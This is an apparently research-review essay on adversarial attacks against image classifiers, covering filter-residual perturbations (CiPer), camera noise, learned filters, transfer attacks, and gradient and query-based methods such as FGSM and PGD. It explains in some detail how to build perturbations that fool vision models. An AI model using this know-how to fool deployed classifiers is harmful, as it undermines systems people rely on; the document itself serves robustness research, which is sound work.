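In a direct test, the experimenter would photograph a motionless object 100 times under steady light, with the camera on a tripod and its settings fixed. Averaging the photographs gives an image, M, with a tenth of the random noise in a single photograph. Subtracting M from any one photograph leaves random noise with almost no scene detail, and filtering M gives a residual with almost no random noise. M still contains the sensor's fixed pattern, but the experimenter can estimate this pattern from repeated photographs of an evenly lit white surface and remove it.

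The classifier then sees M with one of three perturbations, all scaled to the same PSNR:

- the camera noise;
- the residual M − F(M), which contains only the scene;
- artificial Gaussian noise, as a control.

If camera noise explains CiPer's effect, it should cause more errors than the Gaussian noise and about as many as the ordinary CiPer perturbation. If edges explain the effect, the scene residual should cause most of the errors. The comparison should use crops at the sensor's full resolution, because shrinking the photographs would remove the noise being tested.

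An easier check, which requires no new photographs, is to add the residual of one picture to another picture from the same camera. The noise has the same statistics, but the edges in the residual no longer line up with the objects in the picture. A sharp fall in the error rate would mean that the attack's success depends on the match between residual and scene.

### What camera noise does on its own

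Real noise can change a classifier's prediction even if CiPer doesn't depend on it. In *Really natural adversarial examples*, Pedraza, Deniz and Bueno (2021) pointed a fixed camera at a static object, recorded about 100 video frames and classified each one. Nobody altered the frames, so any differences in the predictions had to come from the camera or from small changes in the surroundings.

In the microscope test, a detector trained on diatoms (single-celled algae with glassy shells) got 33 of 90 frames wrong, mistaking a diatom of the genus *Cymbella* for one of the genus *Cocconeis*. The paper reports this as a 63% success rate, but 33 out of 90 is 37%, and 63% is the share of frames the detector got right.

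Pedraza and colleagues tested everyday objects with a Logitech webcam and Xception, a network from the 2010s that classifies 79% of ImageNet pictures correctly. Xception classified a ballpoint pen as a revolver in 60% of the frames. With another webcam, it misclassified nearly half of the frames.

The experimenters moved the pen about while watching the live classification and began recording once the label started to flicker, so these percentages don't estimate how often camera noise causes errors in general. The search found views near the network's decision boundary, where almost any disturbance might change the label. Because the search used the classifier's outputs, the choice of view was close to a query-based attack, even though the noise was natural.

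Pedraza and colleagues then compared the natural differences between frames with the perturbations produced by three attack algorithms. DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that alters the label, changed the image by an L2 distance of about 0.7, while the camera's frames differed by 2.7 to 4.0. An optimised perturbation can therefore be several times smaller than the noise already in the picture.

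The exact sizes are less certain. In one test the paper reports an L2 distance of 3.89 and a PSNR of 31.9 dB, but that distance would give a PSNR of 42.5 dB over the 299 × 299 × 3 values that Xception receives. The table notes also wrongly describe a lower PSNR as a sign of greater similarity. By both measures, the camera's differences are still larger than DeepFool's in all the webcam tests.

### Changing the light and the exposure

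A larger experiment deliberately varied the camera settings. Baek, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, displayed 2,000 ImageNet pictures on a screen in a dark room and photographed them with the ceiling lamps on and off. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-ES, has 202,000 photographs. For the test half, they photographed each of 1,000 pictures at 27 manual settings, combining three values each of ISO, shutter speed and aperture (the width of the lens opening), and five times with automatic exposure. The table gives the accuracy of four classifiers in per cent.

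| Classifier | Original pictures | Automatic exposure | Average of manual settings | Best manual setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.3 | 32.2 | 50.2 | 80.1 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 88.1 | 51.4 | 58.1 | 83.8 |
| SwinV2-B | 92.0 | 60.1 | 65.6 | 89.0 |
| DINOv2-g | 94.7 | 84.3 | 79.6 | 94.2 |

ResNet-50 lost 36 points on average over the manual settings, a relative drop of 42%. DINOv2-g, a network from 2023 with 1.1 billion parameters, lost 15 points.

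Noise is probably a minor cause of these losses. The exposure differs by a factor of about 160,000 between the darkest and brightest combinations, because the shutter time differs by a factor of 250, the ISO by 64 and the light through the aperture by about 10. Some of the photographs are nearly black or washed out, and Baek and colleagues note that some have lost the features a classifier would need.

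The best setting is more informative about ordinary noise. Photographs taken with it still contain shot noise, read noise, and the effects of interpolation and compression, yet ResNet-50 loses only 6 points of accuracy on them and DINOv2-g loses half a point. Baek and colleagues chose this setting by its accuracy on the same test photographs, so the true losses may be slightly larger.

Switching the lamps on or off changed accuracy by 2.4 to 4.4 points under automatic exposure and by up to 18 points at some manual settings. The lamps may have mattered less than they would in an ordinary room, because a screen gives off its own light.

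### Prints, real objects and a failed replication

The successor dataset, ImageNet-ES Diverse, uses prints instead of a screen. In *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, Baek, Han and colleagues (2025) printed 1,000 pictures and photographed them under six lighting conditions, again with 27 manual settings and five automatic shots, for a total of 192,000 photographs. The average accuracy of 12 classifiers fell from 90.7% on the originals to 34.2% with automatic exposure and 21.4% across the manual settings.

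*Measurement Plasticity* (2025) uses both datasets and describes the printed one as the more realistic test under room lighting. Taken at face value, its numbers would mean that an ordinary camera on automatic settings makes modern classifiers wrong about two-thirds of the time.

Yuan and colleagues doubted this and repeated the experiment with 20 of the printed pictures. They had no access to the original print files, so they worked from the published description. They printed each picture both at its original pixel size, which at 600 dots per inch makes a 500-pixel picture about 2 cm wide, and enlarged to 13 cm. They photographed each version with and without zoom, which gave four set-ups. The table shows the average accuracy of 12 classifiers, in per cent, on the same 20 pictures throughout.

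| Set-up | Automatic exposure | Average of manual settings |
|---|---|---|
| Released dataset | 28.4 | 19.8 |
| Small print, no zoom | 53.9 | 31.2 |
| Small print, zoom | 60.9 | 37.4 |
| Large print, no zoom | 86.3 | 56.4 |
| Large print, zoom | 87.6 | 58.9 |

A larger print alone raised accuracy by 32 points. Much of what looked like sensitivity to light and camera settings can therefore come from how the print was made and framed. Manual settings still gave much lower accuracy than automatic exposure on the large prints, so badly chosen exposures reduce accuracy even when the print is good.

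Yuan and colleagues could not determine why the released photographs are so much harder. These photographs look darker and blurrier than the new ones, possibly because of the exposure meter. When a small picture sits on a large white page, the camera may set its exposure for the page and leave the picture too dark. Differences in printing, lighting and camera could also have contributed. Twenty pictures are too few for precise figures.

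The replication also weakened the main claim of the 2025 paper. Baek and colleagues had proposed Lens, a method that takes several photographs at different settings and keeps the one on which the classifier is most confident. On the 20 released pictures, Lens reached 49.0% accuracy, compared with 28.4% for automatic exposure, but it did slightly worse than automatic exposure in all four new set-ups. Yuan and colleagues also photographed four scale models (a dog, two cars and a frog) under three kinds of lighting. Lens reached 51.4% accuracy and automatic exposure 62.5%, though four objects are weak evidence about real scenes.

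### Traces that classifiers pick up

A camera can influence a network's internal representation of a picture without causing an error. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (*Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, 2025) studied 47 visual encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers for other programs to use. They trained a simple classifier to predict from these numbers which of nine manufacturers made the camera. To keep the classifier from relying on the subject of the photograph, they masked 95% of each picture and tested it on pictures by photographers whose work was not in its training data.

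Random guessing would be right 11% of the time. Every encoder trained on pictures paired with text exceeded 20%, and some exceeded 30%. The encoders therefore retain something about the camera, although the experiment doesn't show whether it is sensor noise, the manufacturer's processing or remaining hints of the scene.

Ramos and colleagues also altered ImageNet pictures and tested whether a classifier could identify the changes. With the best of the encoders trained on pictures and text, the classifier distinguished between three levels of sharpening with more than 80% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing. CiPer-P with a smoothing filter also sharpens the picture, so a network could react to the sharpening even if the photograph contained no camera noise.

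## How much accuracy is lost, and is it more than random noise costs?

Agarwal and colleagues tested CiPer on five convolutional networks and five image collections, and it lowered the accuracy of every network. A convolutional network slides small grids of learned weights across the picture, so its first layer works much like a set of image filters. The networks included VGG-16, ResNet-50, VGG-Face (which recognises faces) and a deeper custom network. The collections were MNIST digits, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (pictures of the same size as CIFAR-10, but in 100 classes), Tiny ImageNet and pictures of faces.

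| Network and dataset | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under CiPer | Loss in points | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 74.8% | 57.4% | 17.4 | 23.3% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 47.4% | 33.0% | 14.4 | 30.4% |
| Custom network, CIFAR-10 | 88.5% | 67.8% | 20.7 | 23.4% |
| Custom network, CIFAR-100 | 65.1% | 34.8% | 30.3 | 46.5% |

These losses are far too large to be due to chance. Sampling error is about half a percentage point on the usual 10,000-image test sets for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

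The custom network classified clean pictures more accurately than VGG-16 but lost more points on both datasets. On CIFAR-100, its lead shrank from 17.7 points to 1.8, so good clean accuracy gave little protection there. ResNet-50 similarly lost part of its advantage over AlexNet on corrupted photographs.

VGG-16's clean accuracy of 74.8% was low for 2020, when well-trained networks of this type exceeded 90% on CIFAR-10. The custom network's results suggest that poor training doesn't fully explain the accuracy losses, but neither network represents the best classifiers of the time.

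For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, the paper gives the loss both as 17.4 points and as 23.3%, which is the relative drop (17.4/74.8 = 0.233). It is unclear whether the loss of "more than 33%" on Tiny ImageNet, given in the abstract, is also a relative drop or is in percentage points. If it is relative, VGG-16 lost 23% on CIFAR-10, 30% on CIFAR-100 and a little over 33% on Tiny ImageNet, a plausible sequence for datasets with 10, 100 and 200 classes. If it is in percentage points, the loss on Tiny ImageNet was about twice as large as on either CIFAR dataset. The relative reading seems more likely, though the networks may have been trained differently on each dataset.

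Agarwal and colleagues also attacked the recognition of face attributes, such as glasses or a smile. Accuracy losses on this task are hard to compare with losses on the other tasks. If an attribute is either present or absent, and both are equally common, guessing is right 50% of the time. A classifier that falls from 90% to 70% has lost half its advantage over guessing, although the relative drop in accuracy is only 22%. On CIFAR-100, guessing is right 1% of the time, so the relative drop and the loss of advantage are almost the same.

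### Subtracting usually costs more than adding

CiPer-S usually lowered accuracy more than CiPer-P did. Comparing the two at the same φ controls for the amount of change, except that clipping gives CiPer-S a slight advantage.

The difference in accuracy between adding and subtracting the residual suggests that classifiers respond to how the perturbation lines up with the picture. If only its size mattered, adding and subtracting would lower accuracy by about the same amount. The same would be true if the residual were symmetric random noise unrelated to the picture, because such noise and its negative are equally likely.

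With a smoothing filter, CiPer-S probably lowers accuracy more than CiPer-P because it weakens fine detail, while CiPer-P exaggerates it. A network that depends on fine texture would probably lose more accuracy when that texture is weakened than when it is exaggerated.

### Two weak controls

Agarwal and colleagues compared CiPer with Gaussian noise, which lowered VGG-16's accuracy by 3 and 4.5 points. Each loss is less than a third of the loss CiPer caused for the same network on either CIFAR dataset. Because the noise was not the same size as CiPer's perturbation, this gap may not mean that the filter residual is much more harmful than random noise.

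The size of the mismatch needed to explain the result depends on how quickly errors increase with noise. Suppose CiPer reduces accuracy five times as much as the Gaussian noise does. If the loss grows in proportion to the noise's standard deviation, the noise would need a PSNR 14 dB lower to cause the same loss. If the loss grows in proportion to the variance, 7 dB would be enough. A gap of 7 dB is not unusual, since raising φ from 0.4 to 0.9 changes CiPer's own PSNR by the same amount. The Gaussian test therefore can't separate the effect of the pattern from that of its strength.

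The second comparison was with a universal perturbation, a single pattern that an attacker computes in advance to fool a classifier on many pictures. Agarwal and colleagues computed theirs on CIFAR-10 and then used it on CIFAR-100.

This puts the universal perturbation at a disadvantage, because the attacker computed it for a ten-class classifier, while CiPer derives a new pattern from each CIFAR-100 picture. The comparison is reasonable for an attacker who has no access to a CIFAR-100 classifier. It doesn't show how CiPer compares with a universal perturbation made for CIFAR-100, or with random noise of the same size.

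### Noise at the same PSNR

In a May 2026 preprint, Warnecke and Rieck ran a better-controlled test of a similar attack on three convolutional networks trained on ImageNet: VGG-13, ResNet-50 and Inception-V3. They tested on 5,000 of the 10,000 photographs in ImageNetV2, none of which appear in ImageNet, and kept the rest for a second experiment.

Explanation methods mark the pixels that contribute most to a classifier's decision, and the resulting maps often look like drawings of the picture's edges. Under some conditions, these maps also equal the gradient that a white-box attacker would use. Warnecke and Rieck therefore reasoned that an edge detector might roughly substitute for the gradient without any access to the classifier, and they based their fixed attack on this idea.

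This is the Sobel attack described earlier, which makes the same change to all three colour channels. Subtracting the edges worked slightly better than adding them, so Warnecke and Rieck reported only that version.

The control attack subtracted random noise instead. Gaussian values were made positive so that they would only darken pixels, as the Sobel edge attack does, and then scaled to give the same PSNR as that attack. The noise changed more predictions than the edge attack on VGG-13, about the same number on ResNet-50 and slightly fewer on Inception-V3, so the edge pattern had no consistent advantage over noise.

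The noise in this test only darkens pixels, while ordinary Gaussian noise brightens some and darkens others. The amount of darkening follows the positive half of a Gaussian, whose mean is 0.80 times the full Gaussian's standard deviation, so 64% of the mean squared change is an even darkening of the whole picture. At a PSNR of 20 dB, the picture darkens by about 20 steps out of 255, with random speckle of about 15 steps. Ordinary noise at the same PSNR would have 25.5 steps of speckle. Classifiers usually tolerate a moderate change in brightness better than speckle, so ordinary noise might have lowered accuracy even more.

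Warnecke and Rieck also point out that the noise changes every pixel, while the edge attack changes only small parts of the picture. If the entire change at 20 dB fell on a tenth of the pixels, each of those pixels would typically move by 81 steps. A fairer control would keep the size and position of every change in the edge attack but choose its sign at random. This would preserve the PSNR, apart from clipping, and remove the regular pattern of light and dark. The same control would work for CiPer.

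The results don't transfer directly to CiPer because the Sobel attack draws dark outlines, while CiPer-S with a smoothing filter blurs the image. Warnecke and Rieck also ran the attack with a Laplacian of Gaussian, one of CiPer's seven filters, but they matched the noise only to the Sobel version. They state in their introduction that blurring filters do worse than their own learned filter at the same PSNR, but they did not test CiPer.

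Their success rate also differs from lost accuracy because it counts every changed prediction, including changes on pictures that the classifier already got wrong. Suppose a classifier gets 70 of 100 pictures right and an attack changes 27 predictions. If 14 go from right to wrong, 10 from one wrong label to another and 3 from wrong to right, the success rate is 27%, but accuracy falls by 11 points.

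### A filter trained to cause errors

In the second experiment, Warnecke and Rieck used an optimiser to choose the filter. A 3×3 filter has nine weights for each colour channel, or 27 in total. The optimiser starts with random weights, applies the filter to a set of training pictures and adds the output to them. It then adjusts the weights to make the classifier less likely to keep its original prediction. A penalty on large weights limits the strength of the perturbation.

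Training therefore requires full access to a classifier. After training, the attacker can apply the filter to any picture in a single pass, without any queries.

Warnecke and Rieck repeated the training with different penalties and picked filters with a PSNR close to 20 dB. On VGG-13, the success rate rose from 27% with the fixed edge filter to 56% with a learned filter trained on only 100 pictures. With 1,000 training pictures, the rate doubled on ResNet-50 and tripled on Inception-V3. Using a 5×5 filter improved the results further, while increasing the training set from 1,000 to 3,000 pictures helped less.

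Warnecke and Rieck acknowledge that a perturbation at 20 dB is more visible than one at 30 dB. They also don't compare the learned filter with random noise. On VGG-13, noise had already beaten the fixed edge filter, so the learned filter's gain over noise must be smaller than the rise from 27% to 56%.

In one colour channel of the published filter that the optimiser found for ResNet-50, the centre pixel has a weight of −1, its four direct neighbours have weights of about 0.8, and the four corners have weights of about −0.53. These weights are rescaled so that the largest has a size of 1.

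The filter works mostly on detail at the scale of single pixels. Its weights add up to 0.10, so it barely responds to flat areas. Its response to vertical stripes one pixel wide is about 1.1 times the brightness variation. For a checkerboard of single pixels, the response is 6.3 times the variation, with the light and dark squares reversed. Adding a little of the output to the image therefore weakens checkerboard detail, and adding more reverses and magnifies it.

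The filter may cause some of the wrong labels by adding a texture that the network associates with objects containing fine, regular lines. With a 5×5 filter at 30 dB, ResNet-50 labelled 39% of the successfully attacked pictures "window screen", whereas an even spread over the 1,000 classes would give each 0.1%. Spider web, harp and shopping basket, which also contain such lines, were among the five most common labels. At 20 dB, the most common label was "swing", at 20%.

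The preprint is inconsistent about how well the learned filters work. The success rates for 3×3 filters are 30% to 80% in its abstract but 45% to 94% in its introduction. According to another passage, the filter trained on Inception-V3 succeeded almost three times as often on ResNet-50 as on Inception-V3. The paper's transfer results imply that this filter fooled ResNet-50 on at most 69% of pictures at 20 dB or 75% at 30 dB, so its success rate on Inception-V3 would be only about a quarter, below both ranges. Two counts in the text are still the placeholders X and Y, so the exact figures may change in a later version.

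### Does the learned filter work on other networks?

Warnecke and Rieck tested each 3×3 filter on the two networks they had not trained it on. The table shows the filter's success rate as a percentage of the rate for the filter trained on the target network.

| Training network | VGG-13, 20 dB | ResNet-50, 20 dB | Inception-V3, 20 dB | VGG-13, 30 dB | ResNet-50, 30 dB | Inception-V3, 30 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
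| VGG-13 | 100 | 102 | 96 | 100 | 98 | 102 |
| ResNet-50 | 93 | 100 | 82 | 50 | 100 | 51 |
| Inception-V3 | 86 | 69 | 100 | 91 | 75 | 100 |

The filter trained on VGG-13 worked almost as well on the other networks as their own filters did. At 20 dB it did slightly better on ResNet-50 than the ResNet-50 filter, which may be because it changed the images more. Its PSNR was 19.9 dB, compared with 20.3 dB for the ResNet-50 filter, so its mean squared change was about 10% larger.

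Transfer was less reliable for the other filters. At 30 dB, the ResNet-50 filter was half as effective on VGG-13 and Inception-V3 as their own filters. An attacker who trains on one network and attacks another cannot know in advance how much of the filter's effect will carry over. The high percentages also show only that the networks share a weakness to these filters. They are measured relative to the success rate of the target network's own filter, which may itself be low.

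This is a transfer attack, unlike CiPer and the fixed Sobel attack. On VGG-13, access to a classifier during training doubled the success rate.

### Can a fixed pattern do better than noise?

The Sobel filter does not consistently beat noise, but other fixed patterns may. *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks with Training-free Hybrid Image Transformation* includes a simple test that compares two kinds of noise. In one, each affected value moves up or down by a fixed amount, with the direction chosen at random. In the other, whole rows of pixels move in the same direction. The size of the change is the same in both, so if they affect the same number of values, they have the same PSNR, apart from clipping.

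Across ten convolutional ImageNet networks, the row pattern had a higher average success rate than random noise at every strength tested, and the gap grew as more pixels changed. Regular structure can therefore make a perturbation more harmful even when the attacker knows nothing about the classifier.

The full attack in that paper draws repeated circles and combines their fine detail with a blurred copy of the picture. Its average success rate was 98.1% when no pixel value could change by more than 25.5 steps, which keeps the PSNR at or above 20 dB. With a limit of 16 steps, which keeps the PSNR at or above 24 dB, the rate was 88.7%. All ten networks had classified the original pictures correctly, so the success rate equals the accuracy lost on those pictures.

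By comparison, Warnecke and Rieck's learned filter changed 56% of VGG-13's predictions at 20 dB after training on 100 pictures. The size of the gap is uncertain because the networks and pictures differ, but the circles needed no classifier, even for training. Evidently, a pattern designed to disrupt a network can do far more damage than edge detection at a similar strength.

The same paper describes the fine detail of other photographs as "unsatisfactory" as a perturbation, which counts against the idea that natural detail is especially harmful in itself. But CiPer uses the picture's own detail, so its perturbation lines up with the edges and textures that the classifier uses, as detail from an unrelated photograph would not. The difference between CiPer-P and CiPer-S is consistent with this alignment contributing to the harm.

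### Small pictures and large photographs

CiPer may also lower accuracy less on larger photographs than it does on CIFAR. A 3×3 filter spans 9% of the width of a CIFAR picture but only 1% of a picture 299 pixels wide. It can therefore erase an eye or the edge of a wheel in a CIFAR picture, while in a larger photograph it mostly affects fine texture and leaves the parts of the object recognisable.

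The experiments with hybrid images support this. Before designing the attack, the researchers blurred ImageNet photographs with Gaussian filters of different widths. On photographs that all ten networks had originally classified correctly, average accuracy stayed close to 100% with a narrow filter. CiPer-S with φ = 1 replaces the picture with its smoothed copy, so a narrow smoothing filter would probably do little damage to such photographs even at full strength. The window would have to be about 28 pixels wide to span the same share of a 299-pixel picture as a 3×3 filter does on CIFAR.

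A follow-up by the original team doesn't settle the matter, because it doesn't report how many of the altered photographs fooled a classifier. In *Exploring Robustness Connection Between Artificial and Natural Adversarial Examples*, Agarwal, Ratha and colleagues (2022) applied the filter attack to 3,000 ImageNet photographs and used the results to train programs that detect altered pictures. These detectors recognised the filtered pictures almost perfectly when they had trained on the same kind, and the team writes that the filter attacks "significantly alter image distribution". A perturbation may therefore be hard for a person to notice and still leave an obvious statistical trace.

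### Transformers and newer models

All the networks in the experiments above were convolutional, and most of the designs date from the 2010s. No one appears to have published a replication of CiPer on current multimodal models or on vision transformers, which divide the picture into patches and compute how each patch relates to all the others. The accuracy losses therefore describe older models, and later work on blur and fine detail offers only indirect evidence about newer ones.

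*In Transformer We Trust?*, a 2026 review, reports that convolutional networks often rely on fine texture, such as a cat's fur, while transformers depend more on overall shape. CiPer with a smoothing filter changes fine detail most and broad shapes least, which is one reason to expect transformers to lose less accuracy. The review also warns that early studies exaggerated transformers' robustness by comparing large ones, trained on a lot of data, with smaller convolutional networks.

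According to the review, transformers lose more accuracy than convolutional networks when an attacker alters the phase of a picture's patterns, meaning the position of their light and dark parts. CiPer with a 3×3 average filter would not exploit this weakness as long as φ is below 0.75 and no values need clipping, because it then changes only the strength of the patterns. Above 0.75, CiPer-S starts to reverse the light and dark parts of the finest patterns.

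*Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) supports the same conclusion. The study tested three transformers on ordinary and adversarial CIFAR-10 pictures after separating their coarse and fine detail. Most of the attacks' effect on transformers came from coarse and medium-scale changes. However, these were optimised attacks, and a network might still depend on fine detail in ordinary pictures even if such attacks leave that detail unchanged.

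Direct tests of blur give mixed results. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) compared five convolutional networks with five transformers. The transformers kept more of their accuracy over most of the range of Gaussian blur, and their advantage increased as the blur made the categories harder to separate.

*Revisiting the Role of Foundation Models in Cell-Level Histopathological Image Analysis* (2026) found that, on small microscope images of cells, transformers had the highest accuracy with and without blur but also lost accuracy fastest as the blur increased. These images are closer in scale to CIFAR images than ordinary photographs are, so a transformer could lose more accuracy than a convolutional network under CiPer-S and still be the more accurate of the two.

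## How does this differ from attacks that use gradients or queries?

CiPer computes its perturbation from the image alone, whereas attacks that use gradients or queries also use information about the classifier. A short calculation shows roughly how much this information helps an attack, and how closely a filter residual would have to align with the gradient to do more harm than random noise.

### The gradient sign attack

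A network's loss L(x, y) measures how badly it does on a picture x with true label y. The loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to y, so it is near zero for a confident correct answer and large for a confident wrong one. The gradient g lists the derivative of the loss with respect to each pixel value. A positive entry means raising that value slightly raises the loss.

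Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. It moves every value by the same amount ε in the direction that raises the loss:

δ = ε · sign(g)

Computing g takes about as much work as a few classifications. To get a particular wrong label t, an attacker instead moves x against the gradient of L(x, t), which makes t more likely.

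On CIFAR-10, an attack with ε = 0.1 made a network of the time misclassify 87% of the pictures, and the network gave its wrong labels an average probability of 97%. The preprocessed pixel values had a standard deviation of about 0.5, so the attack moved each value by about a fifth of a standard deviation. Much simpler models can have this weakness too. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a logistic regression that tells handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% with ε = 0.25.

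### What the gradient is worth

A small perturbation changes the loss by about g·δ, the sum of each gradient entry multiplied by the change to that value. FGSM makes every product positive, so the loss rises by about

ε(|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|) = ε‖g‖₁

If the attacker picks the signs at random instead, each product is as likely to be negative as positive, and the expected change is zero. The variances of the products add up, so the standard deviation of the change is

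ε√(g₁² + g₂² + … + gₙ²) = ε‖g‖₂

With three values and g = (0.5, −0.2, 0.1), FGSM raises the loss by 0.8ε, while random signs move it up or down by about 0.55ε. The gap is small here but grows with the number of values. If the entries of g are roughly Gaussian with standard deviation s, their average absolute value is about 0.80s. Then ‖g‖₁ is about 0.80ns and ‖g‖₂ is about s√n, so their ratio is about 0.80√n.

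| Picture | Values, n | Gain from the gradient sign, relative to the spread of random signs |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 28 × 28 grey | 784 | 22 |
| CIFAR-10, 32 × 32 colour | 3,072 | 44 |
| 224 × 224 colour | 150,528 | 310 |
| 299 × 299 colour | 268,203 | 414 |

For a CIFAR-10 image, random noise would need to be 44 times as large as an FGSM perturbation (a PSNR 33 dB lower) for its typical effect on the loss to be the same size. Even then, the noise would lower the loss about half the time.

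The ratio depends on the gradient being spread over the whole image. If only 1% of the gradient's entries were nonzero, the ratio would fall by a factor of ten, to about 4 on CIFAR-10.

The calculation also treats the loss as linear around the picture. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples arise because networks are close to linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption on networks that are exactly linear within each of many small regions. A picture and its FGSM version usually lay in different regions, and the line between them crossed more boundaries than a line in a random direction. The linear approximation is therefore less accurate in the attack's direction than in a random one, although the attack still works.

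### Repeating the step

Taking one long step is a crude way to use the gradient. According to *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), FGSM caused an error rate of 63% to 69% on ImageNet for every ε from 2 to 32 on the 0–255 scale. Making the step up to sixteen times longer changed the error rate by only about 6 points, presumably because the gradient at the original image poorly predicts the loss farther away.

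Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes short steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y)))

Here α is the step length, and Π is a projection that brings the image back within the allowed distance of the original. With an L-infinity limit, Π clips each pixel value. If a pixel starts at 100 and the limit is 8 levels, the attack can't move it below 92 or above 108.

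*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) measured how much extra gradient steps strengthen an attack on a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist gradient attacks. The network's accuracy on clean pictures was 87.3%. When each pixel value could change by at most 8 levels, the single step of FGSM reduced accuracy to 56.1%, seven steps of PGD reduced it to 50.0% and twenty steps reduced it to 45.8%. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes PGD as the standard attack for evaluating defences.

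The same experiments show how much the attack gains from using the network's exact parameters. Mądry and colleagues ran the seven-step attack on a separately trained copy with the same architecture, data and training method, then passed the resulting pictures to the original network. Its accuracy was 64.2%, compared with 50.0% when the attack used the original's own parameters.

PGD also finds perturbations that a single gradient would miss. Mądry and colleagues found some that had a negative inner product with the gradient at the original image, so under a linear approximation they would have lowered the loss.

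### How close a filter residual would have to come

Perturbations with the same PSNR have the same L2 norm on a given image, so the linear formula depends only on the cosine of the angle between the perturbation and the gradient. The cosine is 1 if the perturbation points along the gradient, 0 if it is perpendicular to the gradient, and negative if it lowers the loss. The table assumes a Gaussian gradient.

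| Direction | Cosine, 32 × 32 colour | Cosine, 224 × 224 colour |
|---|---|---|
| Random signs, typical size | 0.018 | 0.0026 |
| Gradient sign | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Gradient | 1 | 1 |

A filter residual could lie anywhere on this scale. On a large photograph, it would need very little alignment to do better than noise, because a cosine of 0.05 is 19 times the typical value for random signs. On a CIFAR-10 picture, the same cosine is only about three times the typical value.

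In *Prior Convictions* (2018), Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry showed that a perturbation only partly aligned with the gradient can still fool a classifier. They set a random 20% of the signs in an FGSM step to match the gradient and chose the rest at random. With ε = 0.05, the classifier misclassified more than 60% of 1,000 ImageNet images, though that share may include images it already got wrong. On average, such a perturbation achieves a fifth of the gain from a full FGSM step, so its cosine with the gradient is about 0.16. Its PSNR is 26 dB or slightly higher.

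Edge patterns would be powerful attacks if they had a cosine near 0.16. The Sobel attack of Warnecke and Rieck changed 27% of VGG-13's predictions at 20 dB, where the perturbation is twice as large, and had no consistent advantage over noise. The comparison is rough because the networks differ, but it suggests that the Sobel pattern's alignment is very small or changes direction from picture to picture.

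Before clipping, the two forms of CiPer, CiPer-P and CiPer-S, are exact opposites, so their cosines have the same size and opposite signs. If adding the residual raises the loss on a picture, then under the linear formula, subtracting it lowers the loss by the same amount and makes the classifier more certain of the right answer. Yet Agarwal and colleagues found that both forms reduced accuracy.

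Adding the perturbation may harm some pictures while subtracting it harms others. The perturbations may also be too large for the linear formula. The next term in the expansion is ½δᵀHδ, where H contains the second derivatives of the loss. This term has the same value for δ and −δ, so both forms could raise the loss on a single picture. An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by comparing the pictures that each form harms. Little overlap would suggest that the gradient is responsible, and a large overlap would suggest curvature.

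### Do edge maps resemble gradients?

An edge map doesn't give the signs of the gradient's entries, which weakens Warnecke and Rieck's argument that it can roughly substitute for the gradient. A Sobel map, for example, is positive everywhere, even where the gradient is negative. An edge map may show where the gradient is large, but the first-order effect also depends on whether each value moves in the right direction. An attacker who knew the exact size of every gradient entry but guessed the signs would have an expected gain of zero.

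Their own results also count against the argument. If the edge map approximated the gradient, adding and subtracting it should have had opposite effects, but both worked about equally well, with subtraction slightly ahead. Warnecke and Rieck suggest that subtraction works by removing information at the edges, which would make the attack a form of degradation rather than an approximate gradient step.

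The edge-like explanation maps that inspired the attack may also contain little information about the classifier that the attacker wants to fool. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), which Warnecke and Rieck cite for the resemblance between these maps and edges, Adebayo and colleagues replaced the trained weights of networks with random ones. The plain gradient changed, but some explanation methods produced much the same edge-like maps as before, so those maps depended mostly on the picture.

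Another disadvantage of a residual from a small averaging filter is that it has almost no inner product with the smooth part of the gradient. Ilyas and colleagues found that neighbouring entries of the gradient tend to be alike, so averaging the gradient over each block of pixels preserves much of its direction. Within a block, the positive and negative parts of the residual mostly cancel, as −0.2 and +0.2 did in the row of six pixels. Any alignment with the gradient therefore has to come from the gradient's fine-scale part.

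The same finding may explain why noise that moves whole rows of pixels together is more harmful than independent noise. Suppose k neighbouring gradient entries are equal. If the noise moves the k corresponding pixels in the same direction, that direction is still a guess, but the spread of the change in loss is √k times what it would be with independent signs.

### Estimating the gradient with queries

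An attacker who sees the classifier's scores can measure the slope of the loss in any direction v by making a small move of length h:

slope ≈ [L(x + hv) − L(x)] / h

Doing this for one pixel value at a time recovers the whole gradient, but it takes many queries. Ilyas and colleagues put the number at 268,204 for a single gradient of Inception-V3, which takes images of 299 by 299 pixels. ZOO, a 2017 attack that Bhambri and colleagues describe, measures the loss on both sides of the original value, which would double the number, but it uses fewer queries by estimating the slope only for randomly chosen values.

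An attacker can estimate the gradient with fewer queries by using random directions. The attacker measures the slope along each one, multiplies the direction by its slope, and averages the results. With k random directions out of n dimensions, the cosine between the estimate and the gradient is about √(k/n). For a 299 by 299 picture, 100 directions give a cosine of about 0.02 and 1,000 give about 0.06. These are small, but much larger than the typical magnitude for a single random direction, 0.002. The estimate also has a positive cosine with the gradient, which a random perturbation has only half the time.

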